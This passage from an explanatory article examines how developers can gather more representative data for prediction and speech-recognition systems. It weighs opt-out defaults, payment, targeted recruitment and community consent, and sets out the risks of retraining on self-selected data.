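To build such a system, Joren and colleagues train several models and assign each group the one that works best for it. They remove any question that doesn't reliably improve a group's predictions, and show people the expected gain before they answer. On data about sleep apnoea, letting people decline to answer reduced the error rate only from 29.1% to 28.9%, but combining this with a choice among several models reduced it to 24.1%. In one of six medical datasets, a group still got worse predictions after reporting. The researchers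 assumed that people would report whenever it helped them and did not test this with real patients.

These systems reward people for sharing information that improves their own predictions, which is different from asking them to help train the next model. Joren and colleagues warn that retraining on data from a system that people can decline could be misleading. In their example, the correct prediction is "yes" for everyone who reports and "no" for everyone who declines. A developer that retrained only on people who reported would have only "yes" examples, and the new model would be wrong about all 51 people who declined.

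They suggest asking people separately to volunteer data to improve the model, or reweighting the data to match the original mix of groups, which they call an open problem. For speech, a developer could let users record a few sentences and show them how much a personalised recogniser improves. But if personalisation works best for people the recogniser already understands, this offer would attract more data from users who are already well served.

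### Is it right to collect more?

Opt-out rules achieve high coverage partly by treating silence as agreement. Someone who overlooked a switch, or closed a banner thinking that meant refusal, hasn't knowingly agreed. Defenders of opt-out can reply that opt-in rules treat silence as refusal, when some of the mothers who ignored the Australian letter might have been happy to share. A screen that requires an answer and preselects neither option avoids both assumptions, though it will still, rightly, leave out people who say no.

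Paying participants may lead poorer people to sell privacy that richer people can afford to keep. But without payment, the data would come only from people who can afford to work for free, and they would give hours of unpaid work to some of the world's richest companies. A developer can reduce the pressure to sell privacy by buying material that is less private. Scripted sentences and answers about hobbies reveal much less than recordings of someone's daily life. The Illinois project also pays in instalments, so a person who stops after 200 recordings keeps $60.

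Andrus and Villeneuve dispute that more data necessarily helps marginalised groups. Besides the risks of demographic labels described earlier, they warn that collecting more data can expand surveillance in the name of fairness. Voice data adds to this concern, because a classifier that identifies African American English to help improve a speech recogniser could also let a company sort callers by race.

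Their reply is to give the people concerned a say in how organisations collect and use the data. Howard's ownership is one version, although it restricts outsiders more than it restricts Google. Such arrangements are still uncommon. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a research review, describes community consent and participatory governance as underdeveloped.

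Tighter control can also limit the benefit. The Illinois project shares recordings, without names, with companies and researchers who sign its agreement. This allowed 22 teams to compete to improve results on the same data. If Howard's restrictions remain, Black customers of Apple and Amazon may gain little from the new collection. Preventing misuse may justify the restrictions, but the people who contributed their voices should have a say in that decision.

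### Matching the remedy to the cause

A developer should choose a remedy according to why data is missing.

| Remedy | Too few people | The wrong people | Unwillingness caused by bad service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-out default | Adds the most people | Includes most current users, but not people who have quit | Bypasses it |
| Payment | Adds people who want the money | Can improve or worsen the mix, depending on who accepts | Can outweigh it |
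| Clearer explanation | May add people who misunderstood | Depends on who was confused or distrustful | Helps only if people believe sharing will improve the service |
| Direct benefit | Adds people who expect to gain | Worsens the mix if well-served users gain most | Addresses it if badly served users gain |
| Targeted recruitment with help | Adds people from a chosen group | Corrects the mix for groups the developer can identify and reach | Works even if people have given up on the product |

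Targeted recruitment could also improve the service people get, and so make them more willing to share data later. Microsoft has reported accuracy gains of 18% to 60% from using the Illinois recordings. The company could check whether customers with speech disorders became more likely to contribute voice clips after speech recognition improved for them.
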